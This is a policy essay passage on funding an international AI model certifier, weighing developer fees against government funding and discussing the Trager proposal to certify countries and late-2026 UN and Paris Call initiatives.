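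Government funding would remove one cause of leniency, though it would not stop rival blocs from forming. A government-funded certifier doesn't lose income when a developer chooses a competing certifier.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues would avoid much of this by certifying governments rather than developers. Each country would license its own developers, their largest models and big data centres. A new International AI Organization would check whether each country's laws met a common standard and whether its regulator enforced them. Members would restrict AI trade with countries that failed.

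The international inspectors would then seldom need to see a developer's secrets, because the national regulator would act as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". They cite the precedents of aviation, where accidents worldwide fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 even though passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and money laundering, where compliance with international standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Better aircraft explain much of the fall in accidents, however, and Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the money-laundering rules is hard to measure.

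Governments would pay for certification if the fee fell on whoever receives the certificate. If 100 countries each paid $300,000 a year for a regular review of their laws and regulators, the organisation would have $30 million a year, with 1% coming from each member. That looks much safer than relying on six developers to pay $16 million each, but a powerful country's influence would come from its market rather than its fee. If the organisation refused to certify the United States, other members would be required to stop buying American AI, but many would probably ignore the decision.

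The question of developers' fees would also arise for national regulators, because they need funding too. A country could have a law that looks strict and still let its developers choose and pay private examiners. The international standard would therefore need to cover payment, for example by requiring regulators to assign examiners and charge the same fee whatever the verdict. Setting such rules may be the best use of an international body, even if it never tests a model, because they could stop countries from attracting developers with lenient inspectors.

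Trager and colleagues would let countries without a capable regulator ask the organisation to monitor their firms. The organisation could charge for this but would raise little, because the countries most likely to need it have few frontier developers. A country's certificate also gives little information about any particular model, since an honest international inspector could approve a sound national system a week before that system let a dangerous model through.

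### What the UN and Paris calls offer

Governments have begun to discuss an overseer but have not settled how to pay for one. On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to begin work on a common framework for AI risks. The framework would include shared approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Guterres wanted it in place within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December.

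The money discussed in Barbados was for building AI capacity in poorer countries. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to help them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit's closing statement urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared pools of computing chips. These measures would help more countries test models for themselves, but they would not pay for an international certifier.

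The next day Guterres told the Security Council that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Those industries offer no single model for funding oversight. Drug companies pay for most of their American regulator's work on medicines, while the UN's aviation agency inspects governments.

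In a video message to the Barbados summit, President Emmanuel Macron of France said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, and that accepting its principles should be a condition of access to markets. Such a condition could make a fee enforceable, but it would leave open who would collect and spend the fee. American support is also doubtful. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) contrasts the UN's call with September's White House accord, which relies mainly on self-regulation.

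### Are fees worth the trouble?

Supporters of fees can argue that developers create the need for testing and earn the profits, so taxpayers in countries such as Barbados should not have to pay for the testing. Fees can also grow with the work, whereas governments may take years to approve a larger budget. A certifier with its own income could keep testing when a government was late with its dues, as the UN's two largest contributors have been.

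The last advantage is smaller than it seems, because a compulsory fee depends on a law that legislators can repeal. But repealing a law takes longer and attracts more attention than delaying a payment. A certifier with a year's reserves would have time to look for other funding.

Opponents can reply that governments don't need the companies' help. The low budget is less than 3% of the UN's $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026, and the high budget is 22% of it. A group of rich countries that thought the danger was serious could afford even the high budget. If they won't pay that much, it is hard to believe they would shut a leading developer out of their markets for failing a test. Yet governments can also afford the UN, and it still ran short of cash in 2026, so a certifier that relied on them could also run short in a bad year.

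A more troubling objection is that even an annual fee gives the certifier an interest in the industry's survival, since the certifier would eventually close if countries agreed to stop training frontier models. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could advise on that decision without depending on developers' fees.

Governments and developers could also split the bill by type of cost. Under the low budget, governments would pay the $20 million in fixed costs, and each developer would pay $13 million a year to have its two models tested. If a developer left, the certifier would lose $13 million a year in income, but its costs would fall by the same amount once it had reduced its staff. If a government paid late, the certifier would have to cover only that government's share of the $20 million.
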